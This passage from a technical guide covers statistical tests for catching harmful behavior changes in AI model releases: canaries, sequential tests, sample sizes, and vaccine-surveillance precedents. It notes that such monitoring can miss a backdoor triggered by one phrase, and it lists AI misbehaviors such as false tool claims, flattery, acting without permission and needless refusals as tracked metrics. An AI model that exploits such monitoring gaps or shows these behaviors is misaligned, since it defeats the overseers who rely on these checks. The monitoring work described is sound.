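where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. After each prompt or batch of prompts, the network trains on all the results so far to choose a better bet for the next one. It never sees a result before betting on it. The test stops when the running score reaches $1/\alpha$.

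Suppose the network has learned that the new version tends to be more toxic, so it gives low toxicity scores a value of 0.2 and high ones a value of −0.2. If the old answer has a low score and the new answer a high one, the multiplier is 1.4 before the tolerance is applied. In the reverse case, it is 0.6. A tolerance of 0.05 reduces these to 1.33 and 0.57. When both answers get the same score, the running score falls by about 5%. Because the tolerance lowers the running score at every comparison, the test can raise an alarm only if the difference between versions is large enough to outweigh that reduction.

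Richter and colleagues measure that difference as the largest gap in the average value of $\phi$ that any allowed network could produce. If the gap is at most $\epsilon$, the average multiplier is at most $(1+\epsilon)/e^{\epsilon}$, which is never more than 1. The bet then has no expected profit, so Ville's inequality limits the false-alarm rate.

A tolerance of 0.05 on this scale does not correspond to any obvious level of harm. Richter and colleagues therefore measure the distance produced by a change they consider acceptable, such as different sampling settings (which control how randomly the model chooses its words), and use that as the tolerance. The table summarizes their experiments, all with a 5% false-alarm limit.

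| Comparison | Tolerance | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 and copies with its safety training removed | 0 | 48 per copy, up to 2,000 prompts each | Almost 80% detection even for the most similar copies |
| The same model with different random seeds | 0 | 24 for each of three models, up to 4,000 prompts each | False alarms in under 5% of runs |
| Llama 3 and five copies trained further on unrelated tasks | 0.0038 | 24 per copy, up to 4,000 prompts each | All five detected in every run |
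| Translation by Llama 3 and by Aya 23, a multilingual model | 0.0072 | 32 | Detection in nearly every run after 100 prompts |

The five copies trained on unrelated tasks most resemble an ordinary model update. The training wasn't meant to affect toxicity, but average toxicity rose in all five. One of them, trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, became more toxic than a version of Llama 3 that its makers had deliberately "uncensored".

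At two larger tolerances, one of the five copies caused false alarms in 3 of 24 runs, or 12.5%. Chance could explain this, since a test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would produce three or more in 24 runs about 12% of the time. Richter and colleagues also had to estimate the distance between each copy and the original, and if they slightly underestimated it, some of the alarms they counted as false were correct.

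In a canary, the test can flag improvements as well as regressions because it detects any change. In the translation comparison, it raised an alarm even though Aya 23 translated much better than Llama 3. A developer could restrict the network to bets that win only when the new version's answers are more harmful. The test would then check stochastic ordering, and the argument for its false-alarm limit would still apply.

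Shared prompts suit a shadow run better than a live canary, where each user sees only one version. But the false-alarm argument depends only on each version's average score, so the two answers can come from different prompts. A developer could pair each new canary conversation with a randomly chosen control conversation from the same period. The comparison would be noisier because some of the differences in scores would come from the prompts.

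Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the test can miss very isolated changes, such as a backdoor that responds only to a particular phrase. It also needs a reliable score for each answer, which is hard to get for deception. Their figure of "hundreds of prompts" applies to broad shifts in behavior. A harm that occurs in 2 of every 10,000 conversations would probably not appear in a few hundred.

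### Harms that appear late

An app that fails to release memory it no longer needs (a memory leak) may run normally for hours and then crash. Some harmful chatbot behaviors could also take time to cause problems. For example, a model that encourages emotional dependence might seem harmless in the first week and cause trouble in the sixth.

Late harms complicate a canary in two ways. Users join on different days, so the developer has observed some for much longer than others. The new version can also change both how often the harm happens and when. With a memory leak, the ratio of crash rates may be close to 1 in the first few minutes and very high after several hours, in which case there is no constant ratio $r$ of the kind Lindon and Malek estimate.

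*Anytime-Valid Inference Under Outcome Delay* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) avoids modeling the delay. It estimates how many of the users who have joined so far would have been harmed by now if they had all received the new version, and how many if they had all received the old one. The estimate for each version is the number of harmed users in its group divided by the group's share of users. For example, if the canary group has half the users and 200 of them have been harmed, the estimate for the new version is 400.

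To get a confidence sequence, they treat each user's experience under each version as fixed. The only randomness comes from the assignment. The estimate for each group has a margin of error of

$$\sqrt{\left(V + \frac{1}{\eta^2}\right)\ln\frac{4(V\eta^2+1)}{\alpha^2}}, \qquad V = \frac{N(1-s)}{s^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of harmed users in the group, $s$ is that group's share of users, and $\eta$ is a setting that the developer chooses in advance. Suppose the groups are equal, 100 control users and 200 canary users have been harmed, $\eta^2$ is 0.01 and $\alpha$ is 5%. The estimates are 200 ± 50 for the old version and 400 ± 67 for the new one. The new version would therefore have harmed 200 ± 117 more people so far. The interval excludes zero, so the developer can raise an alarm.

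Two versions can be compared by building a separate confidence sequence for each, with half the error budget, and adding their margins. Lindon and Kallus prove that the usual shortcut of treating the difference as a single fair bet fails, because each user's random assignment affects both estimates, often at different times. Suppose a user would be harmed on day 3 by the new version and on day 10 by the old one. If the user is in the canary group, the developer learns of that assignment on day 3. Its effect on the old version's estimate on day 10 is then already known, so it is no longer a fair bet. Using separate sequences avoids this problem, and with many events the combined interval is no wider than the standard conservative benchmark.

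This method assumes very little about how or when harm occurs, but it requires that one user's version doesn't affect another user. It lets the assignment probability vary between users, so a developer can give later arrivals a higher chance of getting the canary. An earlier method by the same researchers assumed that events arrive independently at random times, and it didn't easily allow changes to the assignment probability.

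The main weakness is that the margins are accurate only once many users have been harmed. The confidence sequence for the difference contained the true value throughout in 99% of 200 simulated assignments of 500 users, against a target of 95%, but harm was common in that simulation. With a dozen harmed users, these margins would be unsafe to rely on, and the count test is a better choice.

Early results can also mislead. Lindon and Kallus simulated a treatment that made outcomes happen sooner but reduced their total value, so it looked better at first and worse later. Similarly, a new chatbot could look more harmful than the old one in its second week only because it causes the same problems sooner. The confidence sequence covers only what has happened so far, so Lindon and Kallus expect many teams to keep watching until they have observed every user for a set period.

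They applied the method to a real canary that assigned devices to the old or new version of an app with equal probability. Devices joined when someone opened the app, and the test tracked crashes from running out of memory. It detected an increase in crashes "almost immediately". This shows that the method works on production data, but they published no counts or times, so readers can't tell how much data it needs.

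### Repeated runs of an agent

Developers can also use sequential tests before a release, when they run an AI agent many times on the same task. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the example of a regression check with 50 tasks and 100 runs per task. At $5 to $15 per run, a single check would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

AgentAssay applies Wald's sequential test to the agent's pass rate. Suppose the agent should pass at least 90% of runs, and a drop to 80% counts as a regression. The test keeps a score that starts at 1. Each failed run multiplies the score by 2 (20% divided by 10%), and each passed run multiplies it by 0.89 (80% divided by 90%). With a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power, the test reports a regression when the score reaches 18 and accepts the agent when it falls to 0.105. The test would report a regression if the first five runs failed, and would accept the agent if the first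 20 passed. AgentAssay's other version, which checks the results only once, can also return "inconclusive" when the confidence interval includes the required pass rate.

According to Bhardwaj, a fixed-size test needs about 109 runs at these settings, while a sequential test needs an average of 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has regressed. The 34 appears to be wrong. Wald's formula, which Bhardwaj also uses, gives about 54 runs in both cases, so a sequential test saves about half the runs.

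The measured savings were larger. Across three kinds of task (online shopping, customer support and writing code), the sequential test used about 22 runs, 78% fewer than a fixed test of 100. That is close to the 20 straight passes that would be enough in the example, so one would expect savings of this size from agents that nearly always pass. An agent near the borderline would need many more runs. The full study covered five models and 7,605 runs, and cost $227.

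A pass rate can also miss a change in behavior. In Bhardwaj's experiments, pass/fail testing had no power to detect changes that a "behavioral fingerprint" detected 86% of the time. The fingerprint summarizes how the agent worked, including which tools it used and how its output was structured. A change in the fingerprint doesn't necessarily mean the agent got worse, so a person still has to look at what changed.

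Two of AgentAssay's other ways of saving money need caution. It can reuse recorded runs of the old version, which halves the number of new runs, but the comparison then no longer controls for changes in the serving infrastructure since those runs. It can also start the score above or below 1, based on earlier tests. Under Bhardwaj's bound, a misleading starting score above 1 can multiply the false-alarm rate by up to that score, so starting at 2 could double a 5% rate to 10%.

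### Matching the test to the metric

| Behavioral metric | Suitable test | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Rare harm that is visible in one conversation, such as a false claim to have run a test | Count test | A known traffic split and one event per user |
| Severity score, answer length or number of unrequested actions | Whole-distribution test | A shift of at least a percentage point or so |
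| Toxicity, tone or another score that could change in unexpected ways | Learned bet | A reliable grader and hundreds or thousands of scored answers |
| Harm that builds up over days or weeks | Delayed-outcome test | Many harmed users and a long canary |
| Success on a fixed task | Wald's test on the pass rate | Repeated runs before release |

The count test is the clear choice for the harm in the running example. It excludes the harmless conversations, which make up more than 99.9% of the data and would make a change in the harmful ones hard to detect with a test of the whole distribution.

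If only the worst conversations matter, the count test can also work better for a severity score. The developer chooses a cutoff, such as 8 out of 10, and counts the conversations that reach it. This discards the difference between an 8 and a 10, but it makes a small increase in very severe harm much easier to detect. The developer has to choose the cutoff before the canary starts, because trying several and keeping the most alarming one raises the false-alarm rate, just as peeking does.

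## How much traffic a rare harm takes to detect

In the running example, one day of canary traffic is too little to distinguish a doubling of the harm rate from chance, so the developer has to wait for more data. The wait depends on the old harm rate, the false-alarm rate, the power and the smallest increase the developer wants to catch (the minimum detectable effect). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* points out that benchmark authors can use the same kind of calculation to decide how many questions to write.

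### Solving the running example

Let the control group be $r$ times as large as the canary group. For a rare harm, the canary needs about

$$n \approx \frac{\left(z_\alpha\sqrt{\bar p\,(1+1/r)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_{\text{new}}+p_{\text{old}}/r}\right)^2}{(p_{\text{new}}-p_{\text{old}})^2}$$

conversations, where $\bar p$ is the harm rate in both groups combined. The two $z$ values come from the normal curve. They are 1.645 for a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5% and 0.842 for 80% power.

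With equal groups, $r$ is 1 and this is essentially the formula in *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers. Both square roots are then $\sqrt{0.0003}$, or 0.0173, and

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.487 \times 0.0173}{0.0001}\right)^2 \approx 185{,}000 \text{ conversations per group.}$$

If the control group is so large that the old rate is effectively known, the terms with $1/r$ disappear and $\bar p$ becomes the old rate. This gives the one-sided formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards institute's statistics handbook:

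$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.0001} + 0.842\sqrt{0.0002}}{0.0001}\right)^2 \approx 80{,}000 \text{ conversations in the canary.}$$

At 10,000 conversations a day, that takes eight days. The next table shows the effect of a larger canary, assuming the service handles a million conversations a day and everyone else is in the control group.

| Canary's share of traffic | Conversations needed in the canary | Days | Extra harmful conversations by then |
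|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81,000 | 8.1 | 8 |
| 10% | 93,000 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 20% | 107,000 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 50% | 185,000 | 0.4 | 19 |

Widening the canary from 1% to 10% shortens the wait from eight days to one and causes only about one more harmful conversation. A very small canary therefore protects users from a doubling of the harm rate only slightly better than a larger one, because it has to serve almost as many conversations before anyone can detect the problem. It helps more when the regression is much worse than a doubling or when people react slowly. If reviewers take a day to confirm the flags, a 1% canary causes one extra harmful conversation in the meantime and a 10% canary causes ten.

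The formula slightly underestimates the traffic needed because it assumes that the counts follow a normal distribution. If the old rate is known, an exact Poisson calculation gives about 91,000 conversations, with an alarm at 15 or more harmful ones. The underestimate is proportionally larger for big increases, which take only a few events to detect.

| New harm rate, compared with the old | Conversations by the formula | Conversations by exact calculation |
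|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 1,070,000 | 1,100,000 |
| 1.5 times | 286,000 | 301,000 |
| 2 times | 80,000 | 91,000 |
| 3 times | 24,000 | 30,000 |
| 10 times | 2,300 | 3,000 |

Detecting an increase half as large takes nearly four times the traffic. Planning for a large increase therefore reduces the traffic needed, but *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* calls this the most common error in comparing two groups. If the real increase is 50%, a canary planned for a doubling will detect it only about 40% of the time.

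These figures assume a single look at the data, at the end. A test that bets on a doubling needs 80 harmful conversations for the same power, which would take about 267,000 conversations per group with equal groups.

### How the number grows as harm gets rarer

If both harm rates are ten times lower, the numerator of the formula falls by a factor of 10 and the denominator by a factor of 100, so the canary needs ten times as many conversations. The number of harmful conversations needed stays the same. Detecting a doubling of a known rate always takes about 16 harmful conversations in the canary, eight more than the known rate would produce.

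The table shows this for a larger service with 10 million conversations a day and a 1% canary.

| Old harm rate | Conversations needed in the canary | Time to detect a doubling | Extra harmful conversations a day after a full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,000 | 2 hours | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 | 19 hours | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 800,000 | 8 days | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8 million | 80 days | 10 |
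| 1 in 10 million | 80 million | 2.2 years | 1 |

So a canary first detects the harms that would affect the most people. A doubling from 1 in 10 million may not be worth looking for if the harm is minor. But one extra case a day of help with a biological weapon would be intolerable, and a canary comparison is the wrong tool for finding it.

The table assumes perfect grading. With the grader described earlier, which has 95% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, the running example needs about 770,000 conversations instead of 80,000. For a harm of 1 in a million, the same grader raises the requirement from 8 million to nearly 7 billion, because the rate of false flags stays the same however rare the harm is. If people check the flags, the running example needs only about 85,000 conversations. They would read only about 100 flagged conversations from the canary, plus a sample from the control group.

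### What a canary without an alarm proves

A test with 80% power to detect a doubling of the harm rate misses one real doubling in five, and it misses smaller increases more often. A test may therefore raise no alarm only because it has too little data. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) gives the same warning about new features in Uber's apps.

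The simplest case is a canary with no harmful conversations. If the true harm rate is $p$, the probability that $n$ independent conversations are all harmless is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$. After $n$ harmless conversations, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the harm rate is below $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three. Process Excellence Network, a trade site for quality managers, gives the example of 300 parts that all pass a vibration test, which shows with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are faulty.

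After a day of 10,000 conversations, all harmless, the harm rate in the running example could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Ruling out a doubled rate would take 15,000 harmless conversations in a row, and even the old version would produce such a run only 22% of the time. The rule is more useful for harms that the old version almost never causes. Peeking does not make the rule less reliable, provided the count starts at the beginning of the release and nobody restarts it after a harmful conversation.

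If the canary has produced one harmful conversation, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7, and after two it becomes 6.3. ASTM (2023), an international standards body, publishes a standard method for such upper limits that allows for misclassification if the error rates are reliably known. For example, a grader that misses a fifth of harmful conversations raises the limit by a quarter.

When the old version also causes some harm, the developer needs to show that the new one is not worse by more than the tolerance margin. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. It reverses the usual roles, because the test now starts from the assumption that the new version is worse by the full margin and looks for evidence against it. Treating the old rate as known, and writing $\delta$ for the margin, the canary needs

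$$n \approx \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_{\text{old}}+\delta} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_{\text{new}}}}{p_{\text{old}}+\delta-p_{\text{new}}}\right)^2.$$

The table applies this to the running example in the favorable case where the two versions are equally harmful.

| Largest increase the developer will accept | Conversations needed in the canary | Days at 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | 10 |
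| 50% | 326,000 | 33 |
| 20% | 1,750,000 | 175 |
| 10% | 6,590,000 | 659 |

The number of conversations needed depends on the expected difference between the groups as well as the margin, and the formulas in *Samples in randomized clinical trials with interim analysis* account for this. If the new version is actually 20% more harmful, showing that it is less than 50% more harmful takes about 960,000 conversations, three times as many as in the table.

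Uber uses a rule of this kind for its app features. According to *Building Automated Feature Rollouts on Robust Regression Analysis*, the system keeps monitoring until it has enough users to be 90% confident that no metric has worsened by more than its threshold. For a metric with an average of about 0.8 and a threshold of 3%, it needs about 18,000 users. With the same relative threshold, a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would require about 40,000 times as many users, because almost every conversation scores zero.

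For very rare harms, it seems better to set the margin as an absolute rate based on the harm's severity. If a harm occurs in 1 in a million conversations, ruling out a doubling takes about 10 million conversations, while ruling out a rise to 1 in 100,000 takes only about 475,000, provided that at most one of them is harmful. The developer then has to acknowledge that a fivefold increase could have gone unnoticed.

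### How common real harms are

Companies rarely publish the harm rates these calculations need. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives some of the best figures available, but they describe what users wrote rather than how often the model responded harmfully.

| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
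| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These people are at risk, but the model may well have answered them properly. The harm rate is the share of messages that are risky multiplied by the share of risky messages that get a bad reply. If 1 in 100 replies to messages showing signs of psychosis or mania were bad (an invented figure), the harm rate would be 1 in a million messages. At that rate, a 1% canary on a service with 10 million conversations a day takes 80 days to detect a doubling.

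OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced bad replies by 65% in difficult mental-health conversations and by about 80% in conversations showing emotional reliance, but it did not publish the share of bad replies in live traffic. It also reported that 92% of the new model's replies met its standards on a set of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, up from 27%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the developers built these tests around cases that earlier models had handled poorly, so the 8% failure rate is a poor estimate of the share of bad replies in ordinary use.

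Even the figures for risky messages are uncertain. OpenAI accepts some false positives to find enough of the real cases, and it warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Judging the replies is also hard. Clinicians who rated the same responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

Signs of psychosis or mania are seven times as common per weekly user as per message, so a developer who plans a canary with the per-user rate but counts messages would expect far too many events and end the canary much too early.

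### A precedent in vaccine safety

Vaccine researchers have dealt with this problem for about twenty years. A trial with a few thousand volunteers can't detect a side effect that affects 1 person in 10,000, so monitoring has to continue after approval. In the United States, the Vaccine Safety Datalink collects health records covering more than nine million people a year, and its researchers check for side effects of new vaccines every week.

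Vaccine safety researchers first used Wald's sequential test, which requires a guess at the size of the increase in risk. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recalls that for one new childhood vaccine, the test gave opposite results depending on whether they looked for a 20% increase or a doubling. A test for a large increase can miss a smaller one.

The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff solved this with the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT. It uses whichever increase best fits the data so far. If $c$ is the number of harmful events and $\mu$ is the number expected at the old rate, the best-fitting increase is $c/\mu$, and when $c$ is larger than $\mu$ the logarithm of the score is

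$$\text{LLR} = (\mu - c) + c\ln\frac{c}{\mu}.$$

After eight days of the running example, the canary would typically have 16 harmful conversations against an expected 8, which gives $-8 + 16\ln 2 = 3.09$. After ten days, with 20 against 10, the result is 3.86.

The test needs a higher threshold than the 3.00 (on this logarithmic scale) used for the bets described earlier, because it uses the increase that best fits the data after seeing them. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2017) gives exact thresholds for maxSPRT. If monitoring ends when the old rate would have produced 20 events, the threshold is 3.63. In the running example, the alarm would typically come between the eighth and tenth days.

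With this threshold, a single early event can trigger an alarm. In the running example, one harmful conversation among the first 98 would be enough. Kulldorff and Silva therefore recommend waiting for at least three or four events before raising an alarm, which allows a lower threshold later. The table converts some of their results into conversations at the rate in the running example.

| Longest possible canary (conversations) | Minimum events before an alarm | Power against a doubling | Average conversations before a correct alarm |
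|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 69% | 41,000 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 80% | 50,000 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 92% | 70,000 |
| 200,000 | 3 | 94% | 66,000 |

The second row, for maxSPRT, is especially encouraging for canaries. The test needs at most about 10% more conversations than the 91,000 that a single-look test needs for the same power, and on average a correct alarm comes after about half that many. But maxSPRT treats the old rate as known, so it suits a small canary with a very large control group. Unlike an always-valid test, it also loses its guarantee beyond the planned maximum.

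The best-known success involved a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox (MMRV), licensed in 2005. Doctors could also give the same protection as two separate injections. After about 43,000 doses of the combined vaccine, the weekly checks suggested it was causing about twice as many fever-related seizures as the separate injections. The researchers told the government's vaccine advisers in February 2008, and the advisers dropped their preference for the combined vaccine.

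*Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* reports a follow-up with about twice as many doses. The seizure risk 7 to 10 days after vaccination was 1.98 times as high (confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73), or 4.3 extra seizures per 10,000 doses. To check the automated records, trained analysts read 451 medical charts without knowing which vaccine each child had received. They confirmed that 94% of the cases were acute seizures and 87% were febrile seizures.

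By the formula for a known rate, about 18,000 doses should be enough to detect a doubling of a risk this common. The alarm may have taken longer partly because the weekly test counted seizures over 42 days, although the extra ones came in only four of those days, so the risk over the whole period was only about 1.4 times as high. A canary can lose power in the same way if the developer counts harm across all conversations when the new version is worse in only one kind.

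The system also provided reassurance when doctors reported a few cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, soon after the meningitis vaccine Menactra came into use. The weekly checks found no increase, and vaccination continued. Davis considers this result timely and useful, but notes that a definitive answer required a much larger study. Similarly, a canary that raises no alarm does not definitively rule out a rare harm.

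Researchers still use maxSPRT widely. Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, found some version of it in 61% of 18 recent vaccine studies, and *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* applied it to monthly data. Gandhi and colleagues also describe how early monitoring of the shingles vaccine Shingrix misleadingly suggested a fivefold increase in Guillain-Barré syndrome, which did not last. They note that people who get a vaccine early tend to be at higher risk. A randomized canary avoids this problem because early users of the new version are no different from the control group.

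Sequential tests usually assume that old data stay the same, according to *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, but health records often change later. Canary data also change when a reviewer overturns a flag that an earlier test already counted. It is safer to finish reviewing each conversation before adding it to the score.

### Getting by with less traffic

A developer can reduce the traffic needed by grading only conversations where harm is likely. Suppose all the harm in the running example comes from the 1% of conversations that touch on a risky topic. Within that 1%, the old harm rate is 1 in 100. If the imperfect grader grades only those conversations, it produces about a hundredth as many false flags, and the canary needs about 90,000 conversations instead of 770,000. Only about 900 of them need grading. The saving depends on a topic filter that rarely misses a risky conversation.

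The canary still has to run for over a week, because risky conversations arrive no faster than before. To save time, the developer can oversample risky prompts in an offline test, where about 900 would give the same statistical power. If the prompts are a random sample of real risky conversations, the developer can estimate the harm rate for the whole service by multiplying the rate in the test by the share of traffic that is risky. Handpicked difficult prompts, such as OpenAI's, can show which version handles them better but can't be used to estimate that rate. The developer could also put more at-risk users in the live canary, but they are the people a bad reply could hurt most.

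Offline, the developer can also ask the same question many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

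The researchers used importance sampling to reduce the number of repetitions. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. For example, if the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer in 1 of every 10 tries and the original in 1 of every 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. But rewording a request could change its probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one prompt is little help in predicting the probability for other wordings of the same question.

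Another option is to measure a milder behavior that tends to come before the harm. If a model fails to question a false belief 100 times as often as it actively encourages a dangerous one, detecting a doubling of the milder behavior takes a hundredth of the traffic needed to detect a doubling of the harm. The milder behavior can give early warning but leave the risk of harm uncertain. For example, trials of the combined MMRV vaccine before approval found more fever, but nobody knew whether that meant more seizures. A rise in the milder behavior is a good reason to extend the canary or look more closely, but a lack of change is reassuring only if the two behaviors have risen and fallen together in the past.

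For harms that have never appeared in testing, developers can try to forecast from the near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the harmful behavior. In a larger set of prompts, the worst one is likely to have a higher probability. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests a simple pattern for this growth:

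$$-\ln Q(n) \approx A\,n^{-k},$$

where $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only 1 prompt in $n$ exceeds. The method estimates $A$ and $k$ from the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

As an invented example, suppose that 1 prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has one above 1 in 10,000. The exponent of ten falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. A behavior that looked almost impossible in the test would then probably appear after release.

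When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across a wider range of settings, 72% were that close, and about a third were too low. The researchers extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that real users would ask the same kinds of questions as those in the test. A forecast that could be off by a factor of ten can help the developer decide which harms to look for and how cautiously to start the canary, but it can't show whether harm has doubled.

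### How quickly to expand the canary

Zhao and colleagues compared three ways of deciding when to increase the canary's share, all with a sequential test checking for regressions every hour.

A time-based schedule is fixed in advance, for example 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% of users on successive days, then everyone. It is easy to understand but doesn't depend on the canary's results.

A power-based schedule calculates how many users the test needs to detect the minimum detectable effect, then expands toward that number. For a sequential test with equal groups, Zhao and colleagues use the approximation

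$$n \approx (0.35 - 0.79\ln\beta)\,\bigl(\ln(-2\ln\alpha) - 2\ln\alpha\bigr)\,\frac{v_{\text{new}} + v_{\text{old}}}{\delta^2},$$

where $\beta$ is the chance of missing the effect, $\delta$ is its size and the $v$'s are the variances of the metric. They fitted the first factor to simulations. For a rare harm, each variance is about equal to the harm rate, so the running example needs about 380,000 conversations per group. That is twice the single-look figure, partly because this test looks for changes in both directions. If the observed difference is larger than the minimum, the schedule aims for the smaller number needed to confirm it, so fewer users are exposed to a bad version.

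A risk-based schedule starts from a limit on the total damage. The developer chooses a maximum loss $C$ and an acceptable probability of exceeding it, such as 10%. The data so far, combined with a prior assumption, give an estimate $m$ of the extra harm per conversation and a standard deviation $s$. The total exposure can then be at most

$$N \approx \frac{C}{m + 1.28\,s}.$$

With a limit of 20 extra harmful conversations, $m$ at 0.5 per 10,000 and $s$ at 1 per 10,000, the new version may serve about 112,000 conversations in all. If it has already served 80,000, the next stage can add 32,000. As the evidence improves, $s$ shrinks and the canary can grow faster. In the running example, a limit much below eight would force the canary to stop before it could detect a doubling.

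Zhao and colleagues tested the schedules on a week of data from an Uber feature that had caused no regression. The metric was a yes-or-no outcome that occurred in about 70% of sessions. For each schedule, they ran 200 simulated releases with no change and 200 with an artificial change of about 5%.

| Schedule | Regressions detected | Average hours to detect one | Average hours before a harmless feature reached everyone | Bad releases that exceeded the loss limit |
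|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based (1%, 5%, 20%, 50%) | 97% | 58 | 67 | 12% |
| Time-based (1%, 10%, 20%, 50%) | 99% | 52 | 63 | 22% |
| Power-based | 99% | 54 | 60 | 14% |
| Risk-based | 99% | 44 | 52 | 12% |

False alarms stayed at or below 1.5% for every schedule. The risk-based schedule was the fastest in both kinds of release, and it exceeded the loss limit no more often than the slowest one. This result is promising but comes from a single feature, and Zhao and colleagues warn that different settings could change the ranking. They recommend that companies start with a time-based schedule because it is the easiest to set up.

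A metric that is positive in 70% of sessions is also far easier to measure than a rare harm. The service in the running example handles a million conversations a day. Under the slower time-based schedule, the canary would serve 60,000 conversations in its first two days and reach 80,000 early on the third. A constant 1% canary would reach 80,000 on the eighth day. The slower time-based schedule is therefore reasonable for detecting a harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, provided the developer can grade conversations as fast as they arrive.

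The same schedule would be far too short for a harm that occurs in 1 in a million conversations. Its four stages would serve 760,000 conversations, and a doubled harm rate would produce only one or two harmful ones among them. The new version would then go to everyone, leaving no control group for comparison. Even if the developer held the rollout at 50%, a doubling would take about 37 days to detect.

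## Many metrics, user groups and releases at once

The running example follows one harm through one release. In practice, a developer monitors dozens of behaviors across many user groups, then repeats this a few weeks later for the next version. Each added comparison is another chance of a false alarm, but with too few comparisons, a regression in one behavior or group can be hidden by the average.

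### Why 50 metrics almost guarantee a false alarm

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate stays silent about a harmless release 95% of the time. If a developer runs 50 independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%.$$

If each of 50 metrics has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, a release with no regressions will raise 2.5 false alarms on average. Testing the same metrics separately in ten user groups means 500 tests and about 25 false alarms per release. Always-valid tests don't solve this, because they limit false alarms over time for a single metric.

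The chance of at least one false alarm is smaller when metrics are correlated. Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, simulated eight metrics with no real effect. At least one raised a false alarm in 34% of runs when the metrics were independent, and in 9% when they were almost perfectly correlated. In real experiments at Spotify, the average correlation was only 0.09, so treating the metrics as independent was a fair approximation there. Behavioral metrics may be more strongly correlated, especially if one grader labels them all.

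Lindon and colleagues point out that false alarms slow releases because someone has to diagnose each one. Teams also begin to ignore a noisy test or, according to Schultzberg, spend time checking its results in other ways. Under Google's rule that one failed check fails the whole release, 50 uncorrected metrics would block 92% of harmless versions.

### Three corrections on one example

Suppose a canary tracks five behaviors, each with its own betting score (evidence process). The table ranks the behaviors by score. Each p-value is 1 divided by the score, capped at 100%.

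| Rank | Behavior | Score | p-value | p-value limit at this rank | Score needed at this rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False claims about tools | 130 | 0.8% | 1% | 100 |
| 2 | Flattery | 60 | 1.7% | 2% | 50 |
| 3 | Acting without permission | 35 | 2.9% | 3% | 33.3 |
| 4 | Needless refusals | 22 | 4.5% | 4% | 25 |
| 5 | Invented sources | 0.7 | 100% | 5% | 20 |

Without a correction, the first four would raise an alarm, because their scores are above 20.

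The Bonferroni correction, mentioned earlier for repeated looks, also splits the 5% false-alarm limit equally among the five behaviors. Each behavior gets 1%, so its score has to reach 100, and only the score for false claims about tools would raise an alarm. The chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, the sum of the five limits, however the behaviors are related.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false alarms among all alarms. It finds the last row whose p-value is within the limit for its rank, then flags that row and every row above it. Here that is the third row, so it flags three behaviors. If all five behaviors were unchanged, a 3% cutoff would flag 0.15 of them on average, which is 5% of the three flagged here.

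Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, apply the same rule directly to scores, and call it e-BH. With $K$ behaviors and a limit of $\alpha$, the score at rank $k$ must be at least

$$\frac{K}{k\,\alpha},$$

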